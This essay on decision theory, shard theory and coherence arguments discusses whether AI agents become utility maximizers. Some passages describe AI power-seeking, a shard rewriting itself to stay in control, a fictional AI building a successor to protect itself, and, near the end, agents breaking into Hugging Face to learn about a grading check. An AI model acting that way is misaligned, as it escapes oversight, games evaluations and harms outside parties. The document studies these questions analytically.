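Philosophers met the same difficulty when they asked what it takes for a person's preferences to be inconsistent. In an example from John Broome, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, staying at home to visiting Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home, so his preferences run in a circle. Maurice explains that mountains frighten him and sightseeing bores him, but that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would be cowardly. If staying at home and staying at home after turning down mountaineering are different outcomes, the circle disappears. He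 ranks simply staying at home first, then Rome, then mountaineering, and staying at home after turning down mountaineering last.

But this remedy can remove any circle of preferences by including in each outcome's description the alternative that the person turned down. No outcome then appears in two different choices, so transitivity rules nothing out.

Broome solves this by limiting which differences count. Two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice might pass this test, but the colour of the ticket would not. Where there is no such difference, rationality requires indifference. Transitivity then constrains preferences again, but some preferences also become irrational in themselves. Moderate Humeans deny that any are, holding that a person may prefer anything as long as all her preferences are consistent with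 one another. Broome argues that without his limit their demand for consistency is empty.

*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory*, a 2017 paper, defends the moderate Humean. Standard decision theory assumes that the description of a decision problem captures everything relevant to the agent, and provides no way to judge whether that description is legitimate. On this view, the consistency conditions do rule out some preferences once the description is fixed, but we still need a separate theory of how to choose descriptions. That seems a fair defence of the axioms, but it doesn't help someone watching an unfamiliar agent, because the observer is trying to find out what is relevant to that agent.

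James Dreier discusses the observer's problem in *Rational preference* (1996). Suppose a woman picks X over Y, then Y over Z, then Z over X. Her choices can't prove that her preferences are intransitive, because the Y she turned down and the Y she later picked differ at least in when they were available. Finer descriptions also create preferences that nobody can act on. Maurice might prefer staying at home after turning down Rome to staying at home after turning down the mountains, but nobody can offer him that choice. Dreier suggests asking people whether they were drawing these distinctions. If Maurice says he wasn't, his preferences are inconsistent. An observer can't ask a baby this, and a language model's answer may not describe what produced its choice.

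The kitchen-and-garden agent is inconsistent by Broome's standard, unless something about the rooms, such as warm juice in the garden, could justify its preferences. But this standard concerns how the agent should choose. It doesn't help predict what the agent will do, because a network may respond to features such as wallpaper even if they give nobody a reason to prefer anything.

Banning histories from the descriptions would also be too strict. Richard Ngo gives the example of an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. In any given year, the state of the world may contain no record of whether someone read it a century earlier. Her goal is a reasonable and nontrivial one about the whole sequence of states.

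### Redescribing a risk-averse person

Lara Buchak and Richard Pettigrew have debated a case in which the redescription is less obviously a trick. Buchak's theory of rational choice allows people to care about how risky a gamble is as a whole. The value of a gamble is the utility of its worst prize plus, for each better prize, the gain in utility over the prize just below it multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the total is the expected utility. For a cautious person, r(p) is lower than p, as when r(p) = p².

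Suppose Rhoda is cautious in this way. Winning nothing is worth 0 to her, a small prize is worth 0.2, and a large prize is worth 1. Someone draws one of three tickets at random, and each gamble pays as follows.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small | Small | Small | 0.20 |
| B | Large | Nothing | Small | 0.18 |
| C | Small | Small | Nothing | 0.09 |
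| D | Large | Nothing | Nothing | 0.11 |

Rhoda prefers A to B and D to C. A and B have the same outcome if ticket 3 comes up, and so do C and D, so someone who maximizes expected utility can ignore that ticket in both choices. On the other two tickets, both choices are between a small prize on each and a large prize on one with nothing on the other. Rhoda prefers the small prizes in one choice and the large prize in the other, so no utilities for the three outcomes fit both of her preferences.

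Pettigrew argues that expected utility theory can accommodate such a person if outcomes include the gamble that produced them. In this example one extra outcome is enough. If "nothing, having turned down a certain prize" is worth −1, the expected utility of B is (1 − 1 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.07, less than the 0.2 she gets from A. The expected utilities of C and D are about 0.13 and 0.33, so she still prefers D.

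Buchak calls the numbers for the finer outcomes "utility*", to distinguish them from the utilities of the prizes. She treats Rhoda's desire for a prize as separate from Rhoda's attitude to risk, but utility* combines the two in a single number.

One way to judge the exchange is to count the numbers each account requires. Buchak's theory needs one number for each prize and one curve, and then it predicts Rhoda's choices among gambles she has never seen. A redescription that assigns a separate utility* to each prize in each gamble predicts nothing about a new gamble until someone supplies more numbers, and the obvious way to get them is to use Buchak's formula. But a redescription with a short rule for assigning utility* would be a real competitor. For example, the rule that ending up with nothing is one unit worse after refusing a guaranteed prize makes predictions that sometimes differ from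 Buchak's. The same issue arises for the two-shard agent. Adding the room to the outcome is informative if some short rule links rooms to utilities, but otherwise it just records what the agent did.

### Random goals and keeping options open

Some researchers worry that a capable AI would seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Turner tried to make "almost any goal" precise by asking what an agent would do if its utility function were picked at random from many equally likely ones. The answer depends heavily on what the utility function is defined over.

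For example, an agent might first go left or right and then take one of three actions. All three actions lead to the same end state if it went left, but each leads to a different end state if it went right.

Suppose the agent's utility depends only on which of four end states it reaches, and we draw each state's utility independently from the same continuous distribution. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest utility. Three of the four lie to the right, so going right is best with probability 3/4.

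Now suppose the utility depends on the actions taken. There are six possible action histories, three beginning with left and three with right. If the process draws a utility for each independently, going right is best with probability 1/2. Going left no longer closes off any possibilities, because the agent may care which of the three pointless actions it takes afterwards.

Longer sequences widen the gap. If the agent takes ten further actions after going right, and every sequence leads to a different end state, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 end states on the right and still only one on the left. A random utility function over end states then favours going right with probability 59,049/59,050, while one over action histories still favours it with probability 1/2.

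Turner's example is an agent that looks at a small black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips the first pixel at the start, it "dies", and nothing it does afterwards changes what it sees. Turner takes any utility function, rather than drawing utilities at random, and counts how many of its variants, obtained by swapping utilities between histories, favour staying alive. If utility depends on the sequence of images, the overwhelming majority do, because the number of possible sequences multiplies at every step. If it depends only on the final image, the majority is smaller, because an image of four pixels has only 16 possible forms. If utility depends on the actions as well as the sequence of images, there is no such majority in a deterministic environment like this one. Turner concludes that the best policy for a typical utility function of this kind looks like random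 twitching.

The prediction of survival still holds when an agent cares about the past. A utility function over sequences of observations favours survival even more strongly than one over final states. The prediction fails when utility can depend in arbitrary ways on the agent's own actions.

Watching the agent doesn't help predict its next choice either. Suppose it chooses between juice and the friend many times, and its utility function assigns an independent random number to each complete sequence of choices. Its first choice shows which half of the sequences contains the best one. Within that half, the best sequence is equally likely to continue with juice or with the friend. The same is true after every later choice, so even if the agent has chosen juice a hundred times in a row, the chance that it chooses juice next is still 1/2. If its utility is instead the sum of a fixed value for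 each juice and a fixed value for each time it gets the friend, a single choice reveals all the rest.

An argument that most goals favour gaining power therefore needs a premise about goals, either that they concern outcomes or that they concern actions in some orderly way, as with a wish to visit as many rooms as possible. Counting goals doesn't show whether training tends to produce goals of these kinds. An AI's goals aren't drawn from a uniform distribution, and a different distribution could give a different majority.

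In 2023 Turner criticized his own post on histories as correct in its narrow technical claims but practically irrelevant to alignment, because it treated reward functions as goals and assumed that agents act optimally. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli had already dropped the assumption of optimality. They proved that tendencies to seek power arise in many decision-making procedures that are "retargetable", which roughly means that changing a parameter can redirect them from one set of results to another. Agents made of shards could meet this condition, since rewarding different things in training may change what the agent pursues. But that would have to be shown for the particular agent, and the existence of a utility function over its histories wouldn't show it.

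Even with a utility function over outcomes, the prediction that an agent will seek power may be vague. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but questions how much the claim predicts, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give.

### Separating goals from mistakes

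*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to exclude contrived utility functions once the agent may be irrational. The paper splits an explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which states what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. An explanation fits if the planner, given that reward function, produces the agent's actual policy.

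Without further assumptions any reward function fits, because some planner turns it into the observed policy. To prefer simple explanations, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward together. Three absurd explanations turn out to be among the shortest:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces the same policy whatever the reward.
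- The agent gets a point for each action that its policy prescribes, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent loses a point for each such action, and its planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any explanation that fits must generate the policy when its planner is run on its reward, so it can't be much shorter than the policy itself. Each absurd explanation consists of the policy and a few extra lines, so it is close to that minimum length. Every explanation also has a mirror image of about the same length, in which the agent wants the opposite and its planner reverses the reward before acting on it.

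These results assume a programming language that can express the few extra lines briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the explanation most people would accept is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify human biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They conclude that inferring what someone wants requires assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which no amount of observation can supply.

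For the two-shard agent, the result means that a complete record of its choices can't settle which of them are mistakes. It may want juice in the kitchen and company in the garden, and get both. It may want juice everywhere but have a planner that the garden distracts. Or it may want company everywhere but be unable to resist juice in the kitchen. All three explanations predict the same choices, but they imply different ways to help the agent. In the garden, a helper who accepts the first would leave the agent with its friend, while one who accepts the second would hand it a juice pouch. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees only the policy. Evidence from inside a network could make some of these explanations less plausible, but an observer would still need an assumption to decide which internal component counts as the agent's goal and which as an error.

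### Measures of goal-directedness

Other researchers leave open what the agent really wants and ask how well we can predict its behaviour by assuming it has a goal. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) develops a general mathematical framework for attributing goals in this "as-if" sense and relates it to the theorems about expected utility.

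Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare describing a system as a device, which maps inputs to outputs, with describing it as an agent, which optimises a function. They use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a system is one or the other from its behaviour alone. Their prior favours simpler utility functions, and their model of an agent includes occasional random actions. They demonstrate the method on objects moving around a small grid.

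A much smaller calculation suggests how this would work for the two-shard agent. Suppose there are ten rooms, each with juice behind one door and the friend behind the other, and the sides vary from room to room. Under the device hypothesis, the system has a fixed door for each room, and all 1,024 lists of doors are equally likely. Under the agent hypothesis, it wants either juice or company, with equal probability, and picks the door that leads to what it wants 95 per cent of the time.

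A system that goes to the juice in all ten rooms favours the agent hypothesis by about 300 to 1. One that goes to the juice in five rooms and to the friend in the other five favours the device hypothesis by about 4,000 to 1. Both results disappear if the agent's utility may depend on the room and all 1,024 such utility functions are equally likely. The agent hypothesis then gives any ten choices a probability of 1/1,024, as the device hypothesis does, so no behaviour can favour either. The ratios would also change if the list of devices included short programs such as "go to the juice", so the result depends on what counts as a simple device as well as a simple goal.

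The measure in MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, gives a score instead of a verdict. For a candidate utility function U, they consider agents of every level of competence at pursuing U. When there is a single decision, such an agent applies softmax to β times each action's expected utility. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect play. The score is how much better the best of these models predicts the actual choice than a uniform guess does:

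score = max over β of E[log π_β(action) − log(1/number of actions)]

In their example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model's average log probability is −0.50 and a uniform guess's is −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two actions. A mouse that always avoids it gets the same score, because β can be negative. If the utility function is unknown, the score is the highest that any function in a chosen class achieves.

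The measure gives opposite results for the two-shard agent depending on the class of utility functions allowed. Suppose the agent spends half its time in the kitchen, where it always drinks juice, and half in the garden, where it always visits the friend. A utility function over only "juice" and "friend" predicts the same mixture of choices in both rooms. The best such mixture is half and half, which is no better than a uniform guess, so the score is 0. If the utility function can also depend on the room, it predicts every choice and the score is 0.69. If it can depend only on the two outcomes but the agent spends three quarters of its time in the kitchen, the score rises from 0 to 0.13, although the agent's policy hasn't changed.

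MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions if the class of utility functions is rich enough, so measuring a language model against the text it writes would be uninformative. They avoid this result by choosing variables that exclude the actions, and mention a penalty on complex utility functions as an alternative. But they also think the variables should include an instruction when an agent takes its goal from it. The garden could work like such an instruction for the two-shard agent. Whether to include it depends on what one thinks the room does, which can't be determined from the score.

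MacDermott and colleagues ran experiments in a grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent has to reach a goal without letting the wind push it over a cliff. Policies with more random actions scored as less goal-directed, as expected. When the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, the best policy scored lower with respect to the task's own reward, because doing well on an easier task is weaker evidence of trying. Its score with an unknown utility function stayed high, because the policy headed for the nearest goal squares and so was better predicted by a narrower goal than the official one. The experiments were preliminary, and the method may require too much computation in large environments.

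More recently, researchers have disagreed about whether better measurement can solve these problems. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because a score only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. On that view, the scores of 0 and 0.69 are both correct, and there is no further fact about how goal-directed the two-shard agent is. This conclusion is somewhat stronger than the problem justifies, because once an observer has fixed the variables and the situations, anyone can check the score, and some choices of variables will predict behaviour in new situations better than others.

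*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests an agent by changing its environment in controlled ways, giving it tasks with several goals, and probing its internal representations. For the two-shard agent, this would mean moving the juice, blocking the usual path to it, and checking whether the network represents the room and the juice's location before the agent chooses.

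Testing the agent in a room it has never visited, such as a hallway, would be especially informative. A utility function with a separate entry for each room has no entry for the hallway, so it predicts nothing there. A utility function over juice and company predicts the same choice in the hallway as in every other room. The shard formula also predicts a choice, if someone can first measure how strongly the hallway activates each shard.

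## Arguments that a set of shards would turn into a utility maximizer

Some people accept shard theory's account of how an agent's wants begin, but expect a capable agent to notice its shards working against one another and reorganize itself until it acts on a single utility function over outcomes. (The function must be over outcomes because any deterministic agent already maximizes some utility function over histories.) Their main argument is that an agent made of shards can needlessly give up things that all of its shards want.

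### Trading dogs for diamonds and back

Turner imagined an agent with one shard that cares about dogs and another that cares about diamonds. Suppose the dog shard dominates at the kennels, where the agent gives up 3 diamonds for 1 dog, and the diamond shard dominates at the jeweller's, where it gives up 3 dogs for 1 diamond.

| Place | Change in dogs | Change in diamonds |
|---|---|---|
| Kennels | +1 | −3 |
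| Jeweller's | −3 | +1 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

If the agent had refused both trades, it would have two more dogs and two more diamonds. So if its shards favor ending up with more of each, it has failed by its own standards.

A single exchange rate prevents this. Suppose the agent values a dog as much as r diamonds, whether it is at the kennels or the jeweller's. It gains from the trade at the kennels only if r is more than 3, and from the one at the jeweller's only if r is less than 1/3, so it never makes both. If r is 1, it refuses both. If r is 4, it buys the dog and refuses the diamond, which leaves it with one more dog and three fewer diamonds. That preference may be odd, but no other choice would have given the agent more of one without leaving it with less of the other.

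In the scoring formula, Σ gᵢ(c) × vᵢ(a), the exchange rate in each place is the ratio of the two shards' activations. A single rate means that this ratio is the same everywhere, although both activations may rise and fall together. An agent can avoid losing on the two trades above without having a single rate. With a rate of 2 at the kennels and 1/2 at the jeweller's, it refuses both. But suppose the prices were closer to one-for-one, and it could give 3 diamonds for 2 dogs at the kennels and 3 dogs for 2 diamonds at the jeweller's. It would accept both trades and end up one dog and one diamond short. So how closely the rates have to agree depends on which trades the agent is likely to meet.

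### From avoiding losses to a weighted sum

The same reasoning works for any number of contexts. Each policy leads to an expected number of dogs and an expected number of diamonds, which together make a point on a graph. If the agent can toss a weighted coin to choose between two policies, it can reach every point on the straight line between their points. The set of points it can reach is then convex, meaning it has no dents or holes.

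Call a policy efficient if no other policy gives more of one thing without giving less of the other. When the set is convex, every efficient policy maximizes

λ × (expected dogs) + μ × (expected diamonds)

for some weights λ and μ, neither of them negative and at least one of them positive. To see why, take the point for an efficient policy. The points with more dogs and more diamonds fill the quarter of the graph above and to the right of it, and the agent can't reach any of them. A standard theorem about convex sets guarantees that a straight line can separate two such sets if they don't overlap. So some line passes through the efficient point with everything reachable on one side and everything better on the other. The slope of the line determines the ratio of λ to μ, and that ratio is the exchange rate. Conversely, any policy that maximizes the sum with two positive weights is efficient,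 because a policy with more of one thing and no less of the other would have a larger sum.

Refusing both of the original trades maximizes the sum at any rate between 1/3 and 3. Buying only the dog is best at rates above 3, and buying only the diamond is best at rates below 1/3. Making both trades is never best with positive weights.

The result can fail if the agent can't randomize. Suppose it can have 3 dogs, 3 diamonds, or one of each. One of each is efficient, since neither alternative gives at least as much of both. But with weights λ on dogs and μ on diamonds, its weighted sum is λ + μ, while the larger of 3λ and 3μ is always at least 1.5 × (λ + μ), so no weights select it. If the agent can toss a fair coin between 3 dogs and 3 diamonds, it expects 1.5 of each, and one of each is no longer efficient. This step assumes that the shards value expected numbers of dogs and diamonds. A risk-averse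 shard would need its own utility scale, and the weighted sum would add those utilities instead of dogs and diamonds.

### Shards that care only about the dog in front of them

The argument depends on the assumption that each shard cares about totals across contexts. Suppose instead that the dog shard wants only the dog in front of it at the kennels, and the diamond shard wants only the diamond in the jeweller's window. Then each shard gets what it wants, and neither counts the three dogs that the agent gives up at the jeweller's as a loss. An observer who adds up the dogs and diamonds and concludes that the agent has defeated itself is using a standard that the agent doesn't have.

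In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) defends the view that agents tend to become coherent, but she makes a similar concession. She writes that a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on other days isn't incoherent, so it faces no obvious internal pressure to change.

Some agents whose preferences change with the context lose nothing, even by the observer's standard. The agent that drinks juice in the kitchen and visits its friend in the garden ends the day with one juice and one visit, and no other policy gives it more of one without less of the other. Such preferences are self-defeating only when the agent makes trades that undo one another.

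Shard theory itself gives some reason to expect shards with goals beyond the agent's immediate surroundings. The baby's juice shard began as a reflex and later used the world model to plan for juice that was out of sight. A shard that can plan for juice in the next room could also foresee that another shard will pour it away. The pressure on shards to stop interfering with one another should therefore be weak while they are reflexes and grow as they become planners.

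### What the shards would agree to

Turner accepts much of this. In an online exchange with Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and AI, he agreed that a wide range of minds made of shards would settle into maximizing expected utility, though he considered this a mild claim. His example of interference is a dog shard that makes the agent daydream about dogs while it should be working. The agent gets less done and ends up with fewer dogs and fewer diamonds, so the dog shard and the diamond shard would both favour a way of deciding that prevents this.

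But the agent would judge a utility function by the standards it already has. Turner imagines a utility function that is maximized by a universe tiled half with dog-like squiggles and half with diamond-like ones. If the agent can foresee that result, its shards will bid against adopting the function. He regards a utility function as a rule of thumb that an agent makes for its own use. The agent would work it out mainly for the situations it expects to meet, because deriving a policy for bizarre ones wastes computation.

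Dai asked why this rule of thumb wouldn't turn into explicit expected utility maximization, with one function representing what both shards want. That would stop the shards from interfering with each other, even in unforeseen situations, and would make it easier for the agent to merge with similar agents. He also asked what would prevent the shards, which needn't be clever, from picking a bad utility function by mistake. Competition might force them to become more like maximizers before they were ready. A function that suited an AI's shards also might not suit people.

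Turner's safeguard covers only results the agent can foresee, so it doesn't answer Dai's worry about mistakes. It also doesn't help if rivals leave the agent no time to look ahead. But it does undercut the idea that an agent would accept any utility function at all for the sake of coherence.

The shards also have to agree on which utility function to adopt. The agent would choose an exchange rate above 3 at the kennels and one below 1/3 at the jeweller's. Either rate would prevent the double loss, so the advantages of coherence aren't a reason to choose one over the other. The result may depend on where the agent is when it decides, or on how well each shard bargains.

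A shard that is in control may prefer to stay in control. Suppose a designer tells an agent to use one utility function in some situations and a second one in the rest. One critic of such designs has pointed out that while the agent is using the first, it has a reason to rewrite itself so that it never uses the second. Similarly, shards that plan far ahead might suppress the short-sighted ones and then bargain with one another, which would make the agent coherent even though most of its original shards had not agreed to anything. However, the environment may keep rewarding short-sighted shards, and other shards could combine against one that threatened them all.

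Turner proposed rewarding an AI for getting diamonds so that it would form a diamond shard and keep it as it grew more reflective. In 2022, Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* that this training would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds. Making it intelligent, he argued, would mean rewarding it for solving harder problems, which would strengthen many goals that have little to do with diamonds. The outcome of reflection would then depend sensitively on how the agent resolved the conflicts among its shards. For example, a person who cares much more about the people in front of her than about distant strangers might resolve that conflict by caring more about the strangers or by caring less about everyone.

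Turner answered that an agent that chooses plans mainly by how many diamonds they lead to won't adopt a stable utility function that yields none, because adopting it would lead to no diamonds. That seems right, but he claimed it only for the case where the diamond shard is strong when the shards bargain, and Soares doubted that it would be. Turner also expected the agent to make lots of diamonds, not necessarily as many as possible.

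Richard Ngo describes another way an agent could become coherent, which he calls value systematization. The agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. For example, a girl who likes comforting her brother, sharing lunch with a friend and feeding a stray cat may conclude that she values helping others. This can happen without a loss to trigger it, so it could affect even shards that care only about the dog in front of them. It can also change what the agent wants, since the girl may later decide that her brother has no special claim on her.

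Shard theory explains little of how any of this would happen. One critic complained that it starts with rules such as "if a diamond is nearby, go to it" and ends with shards that behave like rational negotiators, but leaves out the steps between. Turner agreed that there was a substantial gap and said he was trying to write pseudocode for how an agent made of shards might plan reflectively.

### Money pumps and missing preferences

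At the kennels and the jeweller's, the agent had opposite preferences. An agent may also lack a preference altogether, which violates the completeness condition of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Take these three collections:

- A is 6 dogs and 3 diamonds.
- A− is 6 dogs and 2 diamonds.
- B is 5 dogs and 5 diamonds.

The agent prefers A to A− but can't compare B with either. This differs from finding B exactly as good as both, which would imply that A and A− are equally good.

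A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less than it started with. Suppose the agent has A and someone offers it B in exchange. It accepts because it doesn't prefer A to B. Someone then offers A−, which is A minus a diamond, in exchange for B, and the agent accepts because it doesn't prefer B to A−. After both trades, it has lost a diamond and gained nothing.

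Arguments like this underlie the view that Shah disputed in his 2018 post *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. On that view, an agent that departs from expected utility theory must be following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and certainly does better in at least one situation.

In *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) argues that no theorem shows an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. People often cite the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, but it doesn't concern dominated strategies. Money-pump arguments do, but they also require the assumption that an agent's current choice doesn't depend on options it has already passed up.

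Thornley describes an agent that violates this assumption. Its rule is never to choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. When it swaps A for B, it turns down A, so it refuses a later offer of A−, which it likes less than A. It keeps B, which it does not consider a loss. The rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences either, since the agent did not prefer A− to B.

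One critic, who wrote a book on money pumps, objected that the agent has no reason to follow this rule. By the time someone offers it A−, A is gone, and A− is no worse than B, so it shouldn't matter that the agent could once have kept A. Wanting to avoid money pumps isn't reason enough, because the agent could also avoid them by completing its preferences. Thornley replied that he was disputing a prediction about advanced artificial agents, and that anyone who predicts that such agents will maximize expected utility has to rule out agents that follow the rule. This reply is fair, because whether an agent ought to follow a rule is a separate question from whether training could produce one that does.

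Another critic pointed out that real agents don't know which trades are coming. An agent that has turned down two options may later have to choose between slightly worse versions of both, and then it can't obey the rule. That can happen only if the agent has to give up what it holds, since otherwise it can decline both. A forced choice can also hurt an agent with complete preferences. If it prefers B to A, swaps A for B, and then has to exchange B for A−, it ends up worse off than if it had kept A. Both agents lose out because they don't know which trades are coming. The critic's better point is that an agent with complete preferences can compare its present options without remembering everything it has turned down.

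Completing one's preferences also has drawbacks. An agent might have to think a hundred times as long to settle every comparison, and if it settles them arbitrarily instead, its preferences may become circular. An agent with limited computing power might reasonably leave many comparisons open until it has to make them.

Thornley's rule could also help the agent that trades at the kennels and the jeweller's. Suppose it starts with 10 dogs and 10 diamonds and trades until it has 11 dogs and 7 diamonds. The next trade at the jeweller's would leave it with 8 of each. Both shards like that less than the 10 of each it turned down earlier, so the rule forbids the trade. But something in the agent would have to remember the earlier choice and overrule the diamond shard, and shard theory would have to explain how training builds that part.

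### Shards with a veto

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in his 2019 essay *Why Subagents?* that a committee can avoid being exploited without maximizing any single utility function. Each member has its own utility function and can veto any change that lowers it. A committee of a dog shard and a diamond shard would move from A− to A, but it wouldn't swap A for B, because the dog shard would lose a dog. It wouldn't swap B for A either. The committee's final choice therefore depends on what it started with, but no series of trades can leave it worse off, because each member vetoes any trade that would make it lose something.

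Shards that add up their bids behave differently from the committee, because a strong bid can outweigh a weak one and no shard has a veto. But the committee example shows that an agent can keep several sets of wants indefinitely without anyone being able to money-pump it.

In 2023 Wentworth and David Lorell argued that such a committee would have a reason to merge. Suppose it will soon be offered one of two trades, each with probability 1/2.

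| Trade | Change in dogs | Change in diamonds | Who vetoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | +3 | Dog shard |
| Second | +3 | −1 | Diamond shard |
| Average | +1 | +1 | Nobody |

If either member can veto a trade, the committee refuses whichever one is offered and gains nothing. If the members agree beforehand to accept either trade, each expects to gain one of the things it cares about, so both vote for the agreement. From then on, the committee acts as though a dog were worth one diamond. More agreements like this would fill in the committee's missing preferences until it resembled a single utility maximizer.

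This is a better argument for merging than the money pump, because it depends on gains the members would want, not on an adversary who offers chosen trades. But it only works if the members reach the agreement before they know which trade is coming, and if the agreement binds them, because the dog shard will want its veto back if the first trade arrives. Courts and reputations help people make agreements like this, but it's unclear what would hold a shard to one.

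### The case against strong coherence

DragonGod (2023), in *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, doubts that these pressures go far toward producing a utility maximizer. The post defines a strongly coherent system as one whose decisions approximately maximize the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states. It argues that no animal, including humans, is like this, and that deep learning is unlikely to produce such a system. Natural selection favoured fear, play and friendship because they helped animals survive and reproduce, yet animals seem to value these things for their own sake. DragonGod takes this as evidence that selection for a goal tends to produce many separate values, but describes the whole position as speculation held with low confidence.

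One commenter thought the post conflated several claims. Agents may well become goal-directed, and their shards may learn to stop interfering with one another, at least over the things they care about most. But this could happen without the agents becoming utility maximizers in every situation, because rewriting themselves so thoroughly would conflict with what they already want. DragonGod made a similar point by asking whether readers would take a pill that turned them into maximizers of a simple utility function.

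Another commenter argued that agents with malleable values might refuse the pill but still build a separate system that maximizes expected utility, much as humans are now building AI systems unlike themselves. DragonGod replied that people don't know how to design a capable maximizer on purpose, since they produce capable systems only by search and training. The commenter answered that one can always put a mind inside a loop that generates plans and scores them. The commenter conceded that this would be inefficient and, for most goals, a very bad idea, but said that someone with enough determination could make it more efficient.

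In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast from 2025, an AI with many conflicting drives can't work out which of them are its real goals. It postpones that question and builds a successor whose only goal is to make the world safe for the original AI. The original could remain a collection of shards while the successor, which does most of the acting, is close to a utility maximizer.

### Pressure from training and competition

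Grace lists two ways an agent could become coherent besides reforming itself: the people or processes that create it may make it more coherent, and coherent agents may have an advantage over incoherent ones. She grants Shah's point that any behaviour fits some utility function, but thinks it doesn't address the source of the pressure towards coherence. For example, two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the rest, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars behave identically, but only the second couple has a reason to do something different.

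Her more realistic example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, then upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes. It then accepts a $1 discount for limiting the user to evenings. The user now pays $1 more than at the start and can't attend the classes. If the assistant just enjoys agreeing to things, it has done well. But if it wants the user to have both money and a good membership, and weighs these wants differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change.

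Grace expects such changes to be modest. A creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a rate of about twelve, rather than acquire a passion for one particular sequence of trades. It will waste less and so pursue balls more effectively, which is why she thinks coherence tends to make agents more goal-directed. She accepts that nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is, and that it hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) similarly concludes that advanced AI will face some pressure towards coherence, and arguably towards goal-directedness, if it is at least slightly goal-directed to begin with.

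An agent that is content with its own preferences can still face outside pressure to change. The creature that trades fifteen blue balls for a red one on Tuesdays doesn't object to the trade, but its owner may. If she has just refused to trade thirteen blue balls for a red one, the two of them could have got a red ball for two fewer blue balls, so she has a reason to retrain the creature.

In 2026 a commenter revived the dispute under Shah's post by arguing that reinforcement learning selects against some preferences over histories. If an AI keeps paying to trade fruit in a circle, one can always claim that it prefers histories full of circular trades. But the commenter argued that training that grades later outcomes will penalize strategies that trade in circles, so agents come to behave as if they rank the fruit. The commenter concluded that Shah had missed the point of the original argument.

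Someone replied that the argument has two parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, and the second is that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will do dangerous things such as seeking power. Shah's point was that the second part depends on the first. Training might well make an agent care about outcomes, particularly when developers reward a model for answers that a program can check. The person who replied expected powerful future AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But that is a claim about training, and it doesn't follow from a theorem about coherence.

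The reply seems correct, and a theorem of Wentworth's illustrates it. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) concerns a deterministic environment in which value depends only on the state at some final time. If an agent can reach the same two final states from either of two starting points, but chooses a different one from each, then no values for the final states make both choices strictly best. The theorem relies on the assumption about final states, because an agent that cares about the route could have good reason for both choices.

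How far training makes that assumption true depends on what the trainer rewards. Suppose the trainer gives one point for each dog and each diamond gained, and takes one away for each lost, in both places. The agent then loses 3 − 1 = 2 points on each trade, whether at the kennels or the jeweller's. Training will discourage both trades, and the agent will behave as if it had a single exchange rate, which came from the trainer. Now suppose the trainer counts only dogs at the kennels and only diamonds at the jeweller's. Each trade earns a point, so training strengthens both, and the agent that earns the most reward ends up two dogs and two diamonds down. A developer who trains a model on many tasks, each with its own grader, may be closer to the second case than to the first.

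The commenter also cited a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. The commenter argued that agents with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to do this. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), investigators who analysed the agents' transcripts found that the agents broke in to gather information about a grading check that OpenAI never ran.

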